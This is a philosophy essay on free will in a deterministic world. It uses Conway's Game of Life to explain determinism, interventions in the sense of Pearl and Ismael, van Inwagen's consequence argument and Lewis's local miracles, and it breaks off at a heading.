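# Free Will in a Deterministic Agent: Choice, Intervention and Physical Law

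## Determinism, free will and a toy universe with known laws

Free will is the control that people seem to have over their own choices and actions. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city weighs the salary against leaving friends behind, seems able to choose either way, and then decides. A problem arises if this person consists entirely of parts that obey laws. If those laws allow only one outcome from any given starting point, then the state of the world a century ago already determined the decision, before the person was born. Yet the person did weigh the options, and the decision resulted from that weighing. Philosophers have argued for over two thousand years about whether such an agent can choose freely.

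Free will is hard to study in human beings because nobody has a full list of the laws that govern a brain, and there is no agreement on whether those laws are deterministic. In a cellular automaton, the laws are fully known and deterministic. It is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, in which one fixed rule computes every cell's next state from the states of neighbouring cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann created the first one because he wanted a system that could copy itself, and it needed 29 states per cell. The Game of Life, which John Conway introduced in 1970, uses only two. Its laws fit in three lines, and anyone can check them by hand. An agent can be pictured either as a player who changes cells from outside or as a pattern of cells inside.

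### What determinism is

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, "fixes" means that a full description of the state and a full statement of the laws logically entail the description of any later state, as axioms entail a theorem. The state must cover the whole world, or at least a very large part of it. Suppose Mary steps outside at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay out a little longer. A month earlier, the starlight that caught her eye was still outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system at that time did not settle what she would do. Settling it would require the state of everything within a light-month of her.

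Under determinism, an event happens through a particular chain of causes, which may include someone's deliberation. Determinism is therefore different from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) treats this distinction as common ground between the two sides of the debate: if a woman raises her hand because she chose to, then ordinarily her hand would have stayed down had she not chosen to, even if determinism is true.

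Determinism is also distinct from predictability, though most people link the two because of a famous passage by Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position at one instant and could calculate the entire future from them. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. It doesn't require that any creature be able to know the starting state or finish the calculation in time, and parts of an indeterministic world could be quite predictable.

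Determinism is also different from the claim that every event has a cause. A cause can raise the probability of its effect without guaranteeing it, so every event could have a cause even if the laws were chancy. Another reason to leave causes out of the definition is that they don't explain why determinism worries people. Suppose Ted walks to the fridge for a beer because of the football match on television, a slight thirst and fond memories of other Saturdays. These causes look like his reasons for getting a beer, and hardly anyone would feel less free for having them. People worry when the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature are said to entail that Ted gets up. The threat comes from the entailment and from how far back it reaches.

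### What people want from free will

People who call a choice "up to them" usually have two features in mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) names as the ones philosophers cite most often. The first is the ability to do otherwise, which is the power to perform an action other than the one actually performed. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives the example of a person who must now speak or be silent, and who can do either. The second is sourcehood, which means that the agent is the origin of the action in the way free will is thought to need. *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* (Timpe, 2018) sorts theories by which feature they treat as central, where "leeway" means the ability to do otherwise.

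Being able to act differently and being the source of one's action can at least seem separable. John Locke described a man who wakes up in a room with a friend he has been longing to see and gladly stays, not knowing that someone has locked the door. He could not have left, but staying is still his own doing. Conversely, a decision caused by a random twitch in the brain could have gone differently, but the person might well disown it. Determinism appears to threaten both. If only one future is open, it is hard to see how anyone could have acted differently, and if the conditions for an action were in place before the agent's birth, it is hard to see how the action starts with the agent.

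Much of the interest in free will comes from questions about blame and praise. These questions concern what the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls basic desert, in which a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not blaming does any good.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that if determinism is true, no one has free will. Libertarianism combines incompatibilism with the belief that people do have free will, which together imply that determinism is false. It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name. Free-will sceptics hold that no one has the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame or praise. Some argue from determinism. Others think that creatures like us could not have the required kind of control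 under any laws, including laws that involve chance, so they consider the dispute about determinism irrelevant.

For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 professional philosophers, mostly members of philosophy departments in English-speaking countries, to take a survey in late 2020, and 1,785 (23%) finished it. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% towards libertarianism and 11.2% towards there being no free will, while 11.4% gave some other answer. (The shares add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) The most common of the other answers was being undecided, at 4.55% of all respondents, according to PhilPapers' results page, *Free will*. Among departments comparable with those in an earlier survey, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020.

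The survey had no separate option for incompatibilism. Libertarians are incompatibilists by definition, but we cannot tell from the figures how many of the 11.2% who deny free will do so because of determinism. The compatibilist majority is also less uniform than it looks. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* reports that many writers now use "compatibilism" to mean that determinism leaves moral responsibility intact, and that there is a growing consensus that nobody in a deterministic universe is ever able to do otherwise. Some of the 59% may well agree and think that responsibility needs only sourcehood.

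### The Game of Life

Life is played on a grid of square cells, each on ("live") or off ("dead"). Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, gives the rule in the form that Daniel Dennett uses when he argues that a deterministic world can contain avoidable things. For each cell, count the live neighbours:

- if there are exactly two, the cell stays as it is;
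- if there are exactly three, the cell is on at the next step, whatever it was before;
- otherwise the cell is off at the next step.

The rule updates all cells at once, and this world has no other physics. It is deterministic as long as the grid is a closed system, meaning that nothing outside it acts on its cells. Let $s_t$ be the state of the whole grid at step $t$, and let $F$ be the operation of applying the rule to every cell at once. Then $s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$, and applying $F$ to $s_t$ $n$ times gives the state $n$ steps later.

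A block is four live cells in a two-by-two square on an otherwise dead grid. Each live cell touches the other three, so it stays live at the next step. Twelve dead cells surround the block. The eight along its sides each touch two live cells and the four at its corners each touch one, so all twelve stay dead. The next grid is therefore identical, and the block never changes.

In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours and stays on, while each end cell has one and goes off. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come on. The cells above and below the two ends have two live neighbours and stay off, as do the cells farther out, which have at most one. The row is now vertical, and the same rules make it horizontal again on the next step. Life enthusiasts call this pattern a blinker.

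A glider has five live cells. Here it is at five successive steps, with O for a live cell:

```
 step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

After four steps, the glider returns to its original shape one cell lower and one cell to the right, and on an empty grid it keeps moving in that direction forever. The cells themselves do not move. *The Existence of Software* compares the glider to a pattern of lights travelling across a scoreboard while the bulbs stay in place.

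An eater is a small pattern that stays unchanged until a glider runs into it. Live cells then form a bridge between the two. At the next step the bridge dies of overcrowding, taking a piece of each pattern with it. The eater soon regains its missing part, but the remains of the glider die out, and four steps after the encounter only the eater is left. Someone who knows this can predict the glider's fate without computing each cell. This shortcut is less reliable than applying the rule, because a stray live cell nearby can spoil the reaction.

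The glider and the eater also show how determinism differs from fate. The starting grid and the rule determine that the glider will be destroyed. But this happens because an eater is in its way, and the glider would have kept moving on an otherwise identical grid without the eater.

### From patterns to agents

Life can run any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough room and time. Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy published a proof in 1982, showing how to build the basic parts of a digital computer (memory, wires with a clock, and logic gates) from Life patterns. A stream of evenly spaced gliders serves as a wire, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0. The gliders come from a gun, a pattern that emits them at regular intervals (every 30 steps for the Gosper gun). Two gliders that meet at the right angle and the right moment destroy each other. If a gun fires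 an unbroken stream across a stream carrying a message, each glider in the message vanishes along with one from the gun, while each gap lets one of the gun's gliders through. The resulting stream is the message with every 1 and 0 swapped, which is the logical operation "not". Similar arrangements yield "and" and "or", and these operations can be combined to make the circuits of any digital computer. Paul Rendell later built a working Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, on the Life grid; *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes its parts, including eaters and Gosper guns.

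So some pattern in Life could take in signals from its surroundings, store them, compare what would follow from several responses and send out the one that scored best. Such a pattern would be an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on and made of the same stuff. Conway thought it probable that a large enough grid, started at random, would in time produce intelligent, self-reproducing animals. The universality proof does not depend on this conjecture, because it shows only that a suitable starting grid exists. Work on actual patterns is more modest. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* treats the glider as about the simplest thing to which a theory of cognition could apply. It separates the disturbances that destroy a glider from those it survives, and maps how the glider reacts to each one it survives.

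Calling the more elaborate pattern an agent requires two assumptions about minds. The first is that some program could reproduce the processes of perceiving, remembering and deliberating. The second is that running the right program would amount to deliberating, whether it runs on neurons or grid cells. Philosophers call this functionalism, the view that a thought is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. Many people reject the second assumption. In the 2020 survey, 32.1% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is not physical, and a physicalist can also hold that thinking needs living tissue.

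Denying that a pattern of cells could have a mind does not remove the free-will problem. Non-physical minds could still obey deterministic laws, which would raise the same puzzle. A doubter can also use "agent" to mean only a system that gathers information, compares options and acts on the comparison. This definition is enough for asking what the pattern could have done or whether anyone could predict it, but probably not for asking whether it deserves blame, since few people would blame a pattern that understood nothing.

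### A fixed future and an open past

Life differs from most candidate laws of physics in that a grid can have several possible predecessors, although it has only one successor. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, points out that a single live cell, or any two, will vanish at the first step. An empty grid stays empty, so no one who saw only the empty grid could work out which of these three came before it. A block could likewise have been a block one step ago, or any of the four L-shaped triplets made by removing one of its corners. In each triplet, the three live cells have two live neighbours each and stay on, while the missing corner has three and comes on.

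Some patterns cannot arise from any earlier grid. Mathematicians call them Gardens of Eden because they can occur only at the beginning. Edward Moore proved in the early 1960s that such patterns must exist if two grids differing in only finitely many cells have the same successor, and John Myhill proved the converse.

In most deterministic theories in physics, the present state of the world fixes earlier states as well as later ones. Many philosophers build this into the definition of determinism, so that a state and the laws must entail the state at any other time. Life is not deterministic by that standard. It is deterministic only in the forward direction, but that is the direction that makes people worry about their freedom.

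The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that Carl Hoefer, Jenann Ismael and Barry Loewer have each argued for compatibilism partly from the symmetry of physical law. They reason that if past and present fix each other equally, the past has no special authority over what anyone does now. This argument could apply to a pattern in a reversible cellular automaton, one whose rule also runs backwards without ambiguity. It does not apply in Conway's Game of Life, where the past fixes a pattern's choice but cannot be uniquely recovered from it.

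## What happens when an agent intervenes in a cellular automaton

Someone running Life on a computer can pause it, change a few cells by hand and resume it. This is an intervention, meaning that a cause outside the modelled system sets a variable in place of its usual causes. Here the person sets the state of a cell, overriding its usual causes, which are the states of that cell and its eight neighbours one step earlier.

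Suppose the player turns off one corner of a block just before the next update. The remaining three cells form an L-shaped triplet, which the update turns back into a block. Anyone who looked at the grid only after each update could not tell that the player had touched it. Turning off two corners destroys the block, because each remaining cell has at most one live neighbour and dies, and two live cells are too few to turn on a dead cell.

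If the player turns off any one cell of a blinker, the other two die and the grid is empty at the next step. Without the intervention, the blinker would have kept oscillating forever. So the player has made a difference in a world where the starting grid and the rule seemed to allow only one future.

### Putting the player in the model

The player is also part of the world, and determinism is a thesis about the complete state of the world. Let $G_t$ be the grid at step $t$, and let $P_t$ be the state of the player, including everything about the player that bears on what he or she will do. Let $a(P_t, G_t)$ be the set of cells that a player in that state, faced with that grid, flips. Write $G_t \oplus a$ for the grid with those cells flipped, and let $F$ be the Life rule as before. Then

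$$G_{t+1} = F\big(G_t \oplus a(P_t, G_t)\big)$$

$$P_{t+1} = g(P_t, G_t)$$

where $g$ is whatever law governs the player. Assume for now that $g$ and $a$ are deterministic, so that each gives one output for any given input.

A countdown timer can serve as a simple player. Its state is a number that falls by one at each step, and when the number reaches zero, the timer flips the left end cell of a blinker. If the blinker starts out horizontal and the timer starts at 4, the blinker is horizontal at every even step until the timer flips its end cell at step 4, and the grid is empty at step 5. If the same blinker starts with the timer at 6, it survives until step 6, and the grid is empty at step 7.

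The two grids match cell for cell from step 0 to step 4. At step 5 one is empty and the other holds a vertical blinker. The same grid was therefore followed by two different grids, so no rule that takes only the grid as input can always give the right next grid. But $G_t$ and $P_t$ together give exactly one value for each right-hand side, so the pair has exactly one next state. This is true at every step, so the pair at any step determines all later pairs.

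Part of a world can be open to outside influence even though the world as a whole is deterministic. The solar system was open in this way when light from a distant star made Mary stay outside. Someone who mistook the grid for the whole world would see the Life rule fail between steps 4 and 5. The philosopher David Lewis called a local breach of law like this a small miracle. No law is broken in the larger model, because the law for the grid and timer together covers what the timer does.

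If a player tossed a coin and flipped the cell on heads, and the toss were truly random, the player and grid together would be undetermined because of the randomness, not the intervention. They would be undetermined even if the player tossed the coin and never touched the grid, since the result of the toss is part of the player's next state. The timer does intervene, yet the timer and grid together remain fully determined.

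### An intervener made of cells

A player outside the grid can flip a cell against the rule, which no pattern inside can do. A pattern can change a distant cell only by sending something that acts on it through the rule. Here a glider arrives from the upper left and meets a block:

```
  step 0         step 1         step 2         step 3         step 4

. O . . . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .
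. . O . . .    O . O . . .    . . O O . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .
O O O . . .    . O O O . .    O . . . . .    . O O . . .    . . . . . .
. . . . O O    . O . O O O    . O . . . O    . . . . O .    . . . O . .
. . . . O O    . . . . O O    . . . O . O    . . . . O .    . . . . . .
```

At step 0 the glider and the block are both intact. A dead cell between them touches two glider cells and one block cell, and the dead cell below it touches one glider cell and two block cells, so both become live. Crowding then kills most of the live cells. Eleven live cells become seven, then four, then one, and the last cell dies at step 5.

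Suppose a distant pattern releases a glider when it receives a certain signal, and we draw a frame around the block before the glider arrives. Each cell's next state depends on its own present state and its neighbours', so the frame's next contents depend on its present contents and on the ring of cells just outside. If $R_t$ is the contents and $B_t$ the ring, then $R_{t+1} = r(R_t, B_t)$ for some fixed rule $r$. This equation has the same form as the one for the grid and the player. Although the whole grid determines its own future, the contents of the frame do not determine theirs. The block lasts forever if the ring stays dead, but is gone a few steps after a glider crosses the ring on the right line.

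When the timer flipped a cell, it broke the Life rule, but every cell still follows the rule when the glider strikes. The glider counts as an outside influence only because its source is outside the frame. If we widen the frame to include the pattern that produced the glider, the collision is just part of how one system normally runs. Influence can travel one cell per step, so the longer the period we care about, the wider the frame must be. A glider moves more slowly, taking 100 steps to travel 25 cells diagonally.

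Daniel Dennett makes a similar move from outside the grid to inside it in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), his book defending free will in a deterministic world. He begins with hobbyists he calls Life hackers, who design patterns that last. They cannot do this by trial and error, because a grid of a million by a million cells has two to the power of a trillion possible starting states. As Steward explains, they think in terms of gliders, eaters and other familiar objects, and protect their creations from stray collisions. A hacker might put an eater where gliders are likely to arrive. The block in the diagram would also protect whatever lay behind it, though only once.

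The hacker does all of this by choosing the starting grid. But some designs can protect themselves by eating whatever approaches, moving away from it, deflecting it or repairing the damage afterwards. A block that regrows a missing corner is a crude example of repair. This protection happens inside the grid, without outside intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that because Life can run any computation, some patterns may have systems for avoiding harm that are at least as complex as ours.

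Protection of this sort depends on regular laws. If the same glider sometimes destroyed a block and sometimes passed through it, no designer or pattern could make use of it. In an interview with Reason magazine, Dennett says that if our genes affected our risk of disease at random, we could do nothing about it, whereas reliable patterns let us take precautions.

### Intervention as surgery on equations

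The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, treats an intervention as a change to a set of equations. One of Pearl's examples is a circuit in which a multiplier doubles the input ($Y = 2X$) and an adder adds one to the result ($Z = Y + 1$). If the input is 3, then $Y$ is 6 and $Z$ is 7. If someone then sets $Y$ to 0 by hand, the multiplier no longer controls $Y$. Pearl therefore replaces $Y = 2X$ with $Y = 0$ and keeps the adder's equation. The new set gives $Z = 1$, and the input is still 3.

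Pearl calls this surgery, and it gives a different answer from observation. An observer who found $Y$ at 0 in an untouched circuit would conclude that the input was also 0.

Surgery also requires more than a correct set of equations. The same numbers fit a circuit wired in reverse, in which $Z$ is the input, $Y = Z - 1$ and $X = Y/2$. Setting $Y$ to 0 in this circuit makes $X$ equal to 0 and leaves $Z$ unchanged. We could also rewrite the original pair as $2X - 2Y + Z = 1$ and $2X + 2Y - 3Z = -3$, which have the same solutions, but neither is the equation for $Y$, so there is no equation to delete when we set $Y$. A causal model therefore has to specify which mechanism sets which variable, and it assumes that one mechanism can change while the rest stay the same. On Pearl's definition, $Y$ is a cause of $Z$ if the value of $Z$ depends on the value we give $Y$ after removing $Y$'s own equation.

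Life already has this form, because the rule supplies a separate equation for each cell at each step. Turning off the end cell of a blinker means replacing one of these equations with "off" and keeping all the others. The new equations give an empty grid, whereas the original ones gave a vertical blinker. So the end cell being on was a cause of the blinker's survival.

The block is less straightforward, because turning off one corner while the other three are on changes nothing at the next step. The philosopher James Woodward (2007) calls $X$ a total cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ alone would change $Y$, given some values of the other variables. By this definition the corner is a cause, because its state determines whether the block regrows or dies when one other corner is already off.

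Pearl's account also explains why medical researchers assign treatments at random. Patients who choose their own treatment may be influenced by their income or general health, which also affect recovery. Tossing a coin replaces the mechanism that normally decides who gets the drug. The result of the toss can be determined, as long as it is unconnected with the other things that affect recovery. Physicists make the same assumption about experimenters' settings in certain quantum experiments.

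### Interveners need not be free

Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two cases in which an agent's freedom does not help distinguish causes from mere correlations. In one, an experimenter looks up the air pressure and freely decides to set a barometer's dial to match. The dial still correlates with storms, though moving it does not affect the weather. In the other, an experimenter freely gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because being treated raises their hopes.

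These experimenters lack a change that reaches the effect only through the variable they are testing. Some human actions meet this condition and others do not, whether or not they are free. A process without an agent can also meet it. For example, a glider that strikes one block and disturbs nothing else is a good test of what depends on that block, but it is a poor test if the glider's source also fires at the neighbouring patterns. Because this account uses causal terms to define an intervention, it cannot explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts.

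In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) replies that the view he developed with Menzies is closer to Woodward's than Woodward thinks, and that each view has something the other needs. But even if causal concepts make sense only from an agent's point of view, that agent could be deterministic. Making a difference to a grid is not evidence of free will, because the timer and the glider both do it.

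### A world with nothing outside it

In 1913, Bertrand Russell argued that advanced science has no place for causes, because the equations of physics work equally well in both directions, whereas a cause is supposed to act on its effect and not the reverse. Pearl answers that "A causes B" and "B causes A" are claims about different surgeries, the first on the equation for A and the second on the equation for B. He imagines Russell objecting that there is only one model of the world, consisting of all the equations of physics. Pearl accepts this. In a model of the entire universe, he says, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing separates the manipulator from what is manipulated.

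Scientists rarely study the whole universe, though. They study a piece of it and treat the rest as background, and their choice of piece can determine which event seems to be the cause and which the effect. Pearl illustrates this with an old drawing by Descartes of an eye and a hand. If we study only the object and the light coming from it, the hand's movement causes a ray of light to change its angle. If we study only the brain, the light causes the hand to move.

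The same thing happened when the player joined the grid. The timer was outside the grid, but nothing is outside the pair, and the flip at step 4 is just the value of $a(P_4, G_4)$. So Pearl is right that a complete model leaves nobody to intervene, but questions about interventions still have answers. If a Life grid were the whole of reality, nothing outside it could flip a cell at step 50. We can still work out exactly what would come next if that cell were different, by flipping it on paper and applying $F$ to the result.

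The imagined history breaks the rule at step 50, because the earlier steps lead to a grid without the flip. Imagining a different past can't always repair this, because some grids, called Gardens of Eden, have no predecessor under the rule. If we start with a Garden of Eden that has finitely many live cells and turn them off one at a time, we end with the empty grid, which has several predecessors. At least one of those flips must therefore turn a grid with no predecessor into a grid that has one. Reversing that flip would put the world into a state that the rule could never have produced.

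### Ismael's distinction between being determined and being compelled

Jenann Ismael's *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* uses this gap between laws and interventions to answer the fear that the past forces us to act as we do. Ismael points out that the laws of a whole system specify how its history would vary with its starting state. They do not directly specify what would happen if one variable were disconnected from its causes partway through while everything before it stayed the same. Causal claims supply this information. Because the laws don't cover this case, they don't contradict those claims.

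Ismael's main example is a car engine. If an engine were its own universe, a law relating its state at one time to its state at any other would be enough to predict everything it did. But Joe, who wants to be a mechanic, also needs to know how the valves respond to the camshaft at any speed, including speeds that the rest of this engine would never allow. He learns how each part behaves separately when its input varies freely, and then how the parts constrain one another once assembled. The law for the whole engine cannot replace this knowledge, since different arrangements of parts could produce the same overall behaviour, as Pearl's two circuits do.

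In Life the gap is narrower than in an engine, because the rule is already written cell by cell and applies to every possible grid, including those with no predecessor. But causal questions also depend on an instruction to leave the past alone, flip one cell and carry on from there, and that instruction comes from us, not from the rule.

According to Ismael, people fear determinism because they think of a cause as something that pushes its effect into existence, whereas the laws only relate one state of the whole world to another. When we say that one thing influences another, we have always chosen which variables to vary and which to hold fixed. An agent making a decision treats its own action as the thing that varies, since it wants to know what each option would lead to. A psychologist studying the agent treats the action as a result of upbringing and circumstances, and a physicist could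 trace it back to the beginning of the universe. Ismael compares these to views of a building from close up and from far away, where the distant view takes in more but doesn't show that the close one is mistaken.

Part of her case relies on the symmetry of physical law, so it doesn't apply in Life. The rest of her reply holds there, because a rule that assigns each grid one successor does not push anything.

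### Whether this restores freedom

The pattern that releases a glider on a certain signal might first work out that the block will vanish if it fires and remain if it holds back. Both conditionals are true, even though the state of the grid has already fixed whether the pattern will fire. A pattern that ignored them because the outcome was settled would choose worse than one that used them, and the pattern's comparison of the options is part of what settles the outcome. This differs from ordinary compulsion, in which an addict or someone facing a threat may compare options well and still be unable to act on the result. Ismael succeeds in showing that determinism alone puts nobody in that position, and that we are not deluded when we treat our actions as open while we decide.

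She does not show that a determined agent could have acted differently in its actual circumstances. Joe treats the speed of the camshaft as free to vary when he studies the valves, but nobody concludes that the camshaft has a choice. We can build a model of this kind for any part of any system, so the existence of such a model can't be what makes an agent free. The pattern that compares its options differs from the camshaft because it uses such a model to direct what it does. This difference may matter a great deal for free will, but it is a fact about how the pattern works, and the theory of intervention applies equally to the pattern and the camshaft.

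The philosopher John Martin Fischer (2003) makes a related objection to Dennett in a review of *Freedom Evolves*. Dennett thinks that when we seriously ask what is possible, we never hold every detail of the circumstances fixed. Fischer agrees that scientists often have good reason to ask about broader possibilities, partly because nobody knows the past in full detail. But he thinks that when people see several paths open to them, they picture those paths branching off from the actual past, with the laws of nature unchanged. He says a benefit along one of those paths gives me a reason to act only if I can "get there from here". The pattern has no alternative path of this kind, because it has only one continuation once we hold the grid and the rule fixed. To imagine it doing anything else, we have to change a cell. Fischer agrees with compatibilists that people in a deterministic world can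 be morally responsible, but he thinks they lack this kind of freedom and that losing it matters.

Ismael anticipates a complaint like this. She quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson, who wrote that the freedom Dennett offers is not the "ultimate, buck-stopping responsibility" that people want and are sure they have. She grants that Strawson may be right about what people believe, but argues that we should give up the belief, as we gave up familiar ideas about space and time when general relativity replaced them. This is a reasonable response to the idea that causes are pushes, because scientists have found better ways to describe causes. It is less convincing about responsibility, because no experiment has given us a better account of what a wrongdoer deserves. Ismael herself says in a footnote that she has defended treating our choices as free when we decide, and that holding people responsible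 needs a separate argument.

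## The argument that a determined agent never could have done otherwise

Fischer objected that a determined pattern has no path to any alternative once we hold the actual past and the laws fixed. The consequence argument, the best-known argument for incompatibilism, develops this thought. Peter van Inwagen gave an early version in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) and a fuller one in his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). According to the argument, if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and events before we were born. Neither those events nor the laws are up to us, so what follows from them, including what we are doing now, is not up to us either.

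The inference resembles one that people often make. If no one had any choice about whether a storm would reach the coast, and no one had any choice about whether the harbour would flood if it did, then it seems that no one had any choice about the flood.

### The formal version

Let $Np$ mean "p is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". Let $\Box p$ mean that p is necessary, so that it would be true however things had gone. The arrow in $p \to q$ stands for "if p, then q", which is false only when p is true and q is false. Van Inwagen uses two rules of inference:

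- Alpha: from $\Box p$, infer $Np$.
- Beta: from $Np$ and $N(p \to q)$, infer $Nq$.

According to Alpha, no one has a choice about a necessary truth, such as a truth of arithmetic. Beta is the rule behind the storm example. Now let $H$ describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, let $L$ state all the laws of nature, and let $A$ be any truth about what someone did. The derivation, which Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out in full, has seven lines:

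| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box((H \wedge L) \to A)$ | determinism |
| 2 | $\Box(H \to (L \to A))$ | line 1, by logic |
| 3 | $N(H \to (L \to A))$ | line 2 and Alpha |
| 4 | $NH$ | premise: no one has a choice about the past |
| 5 | $N(L \to A)$ | lines 3 and 4, and Beta |
| 6 | $NL$ | premise: no one has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | $NA$ | lines 5 and 6, and Beta |

Since $A$ could be any truth about what anyone did, no one in a deterministic world ever has a choice about any action. To resist this conclusion, a compatibilist who thinks people could have acted differently must reject the premise about the past, the premise about the laws, or Beta.

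### Running the argument in Life

Suppose the pattern that can release a glider at a block compares the two options and holds back at step 500. $H$ is now the statement that the grid at step 0 was $s_0$, $L$ that every later grid results from applying the rule $F$ to the one before, and $A$ that the pattern releases no glider at step 500. Applying $F$ to $s_0$ five hundred times gives the grid at step 500, which shows whether the glider is there. Line 1 can therefore be checked by calculation in Life, whereas in physics it depends on an unproved assumption about the laws.

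The premises also seem true. Nothing the pattern does at step 500 can affect step 0, and no arrangement of cells can change the rule, because the rule applies to every arrangement. The hobbyist who drew the starting grid did have a choice about it, so "no one" has to mean "no pattern on the grid".

Van Inwagen's 1983 definition of determinism requires earlier states to entail later ones and later states to entail earlier ones. Life does not meet this definition, but the derivation uses only the entailment from earlier to later, which holds in Life.

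### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid as van Inwagen first stated it. They first used Alpha and Beta to derive the rule that if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about "p and q". It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q, so by Alpha no one has a choice about that conditional. Applying Beta once with $Np$ and once with $Nq$ then gives $N(p \wedge q)$.

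Suppose I do not toss a coin, though I could have. The coin does not land heads, and I had no choice about that, since I cannot make a coin land heads at will. It does not land tails either, and I had no choice about that for the same reason. But I did have a choice about whether it would land neither heads nor tails, because I could have tossed it. The derived rule therefore fails, and since Alpha seems beyond doubt, Beta must be invalid.

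The example depends on there being no fact about how the coin would have landed. Some theories of counterfactuals imply that either it would have landed heads if I had tossed it, or it would have landed tails, even if nobody could know which. If it would have landed heads, then I could have tossed it, and doing so would have made "it does not land heads" false. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) shows that Beta is valid on one such theory, Robert Stalnaker's, so the refutation is less robust than many philosophers have assumed.

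Van Inwagen himself repaired the argument by changing the meaning of $N$. He now calls a truth untouchable if no one has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. If I had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so "it does not land heads" is not untouchable. The same is true of "it does not land tails", so the coin is no longer a counterexample.

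This definition is equivalent to Michael Huemer's, on which a truth is untouchable if it would still have been true whatever anyone had done, out of all the things they were able to do. Huemer's wording makes it easier to see why the new Beta works. Suppose that p and "if p, then q" would both still have been true whatever I had done. Then q would have been true in every case too. Hausmann turns this into a formal proof from standard principles about counterfactuals. Van Inwagen had thought the new rule less likely to be valid than the old one, of which he was once nearly certain.

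The repair makes the premises more demanding. Calling the past "untouchable" has to mean more than that no one can pick what it was, since the coin's not landing heads was touchable even though no one could pick heads. The philosopher Benjamin Schnieder has complained that much of the argument's appeal comes from premises that sound obvious in ordinary language, and that a technical substitute may not have the same appeal.

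In a deterministic world, the new premises together rule out the ability to do otherwise. The starting grid and the rule entail that the pattern does not release a glider at step 500. If it had released one, either the starting grid would have been different or something would have broken the rule. Anyone who thinks the pattern was able to release the glider therefore has to deny that the past and the laws are both beyond its control.

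### Lewis on breaking laws

David Lewis rejected the premise about the laws. His 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" distinguishes two abilities. The first is the ability to break a law, meaning to do something that would itself violate a law or cause a violation. The second is the ability to do something that would have happened only if a law had been violated beforehand. Lewis denied that anyone has the first ability, but he thought that people in a deterministic world often have the second, for example when they keep a hand down but could have raised it.

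This distinction comes from Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. To find out what would have happened if I had raised my hand, we look at the possible worlds in which I raise it and pick those most similar to the actual one. In judging similarity, Lewis gave most weight to avoiding large and widespread violations of actual law, then to keeping the longest and widest stretch of history unchanged, and then to avoiding small violations. *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (Beebee 2003) illustrates the trade-off with a person who stays at her desk but could have been at the pub ten minutes later. In one world, she sits there until the last tenth of a second, then vanishes and reappears in the pub doorway. In another, a few extra neurons fire after five minutes, she wants a beer, and she walks there. The second world departs from actual history sooner but needs a much smaller miracle, so it is arguably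 closer to the actual one.

We can do the same in Life. The glider could have been there at step 500 if all five of its live cells had come on at once in empty space, against the rule. Suppose instead that turning on a single cell in the pattern's memory at step 490, also against the rule, would have led the pattern to fire ten steps later. That history has one violation instead of five. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so by step 500 the change can have affected only the 21 by 21 square of cells centred on it. After that change, every cell follows the rule, including those that make up the glider. So the firing would not have broken the rule or caused anything else to break it.

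Lewis could then say that the premise about the laws is ambiguous. If it means that no one can do anything that would violate a law or cause a violation, the premise is true but the argument is invalid. If it means that no one can do anything that would have required a violation, the argument is valid but the premise is false. Van Inwagen's repaired definition commits him to the second, more demanding reading.

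Lewis also needs some acts to be impossible for any agent, and Life contains a clear example. Every Garden of Eden contains an orphan, a finite patch of cells that no earlier grid can produce, whatever surrounds the patch. An orphan can be present at step 0, but it could be present at a later step only if something had broken the rule. So a pattern that could build an orphan would be able to break the laws of its world, as would a person who could throw a stone faster than light.

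### Beebee's objection

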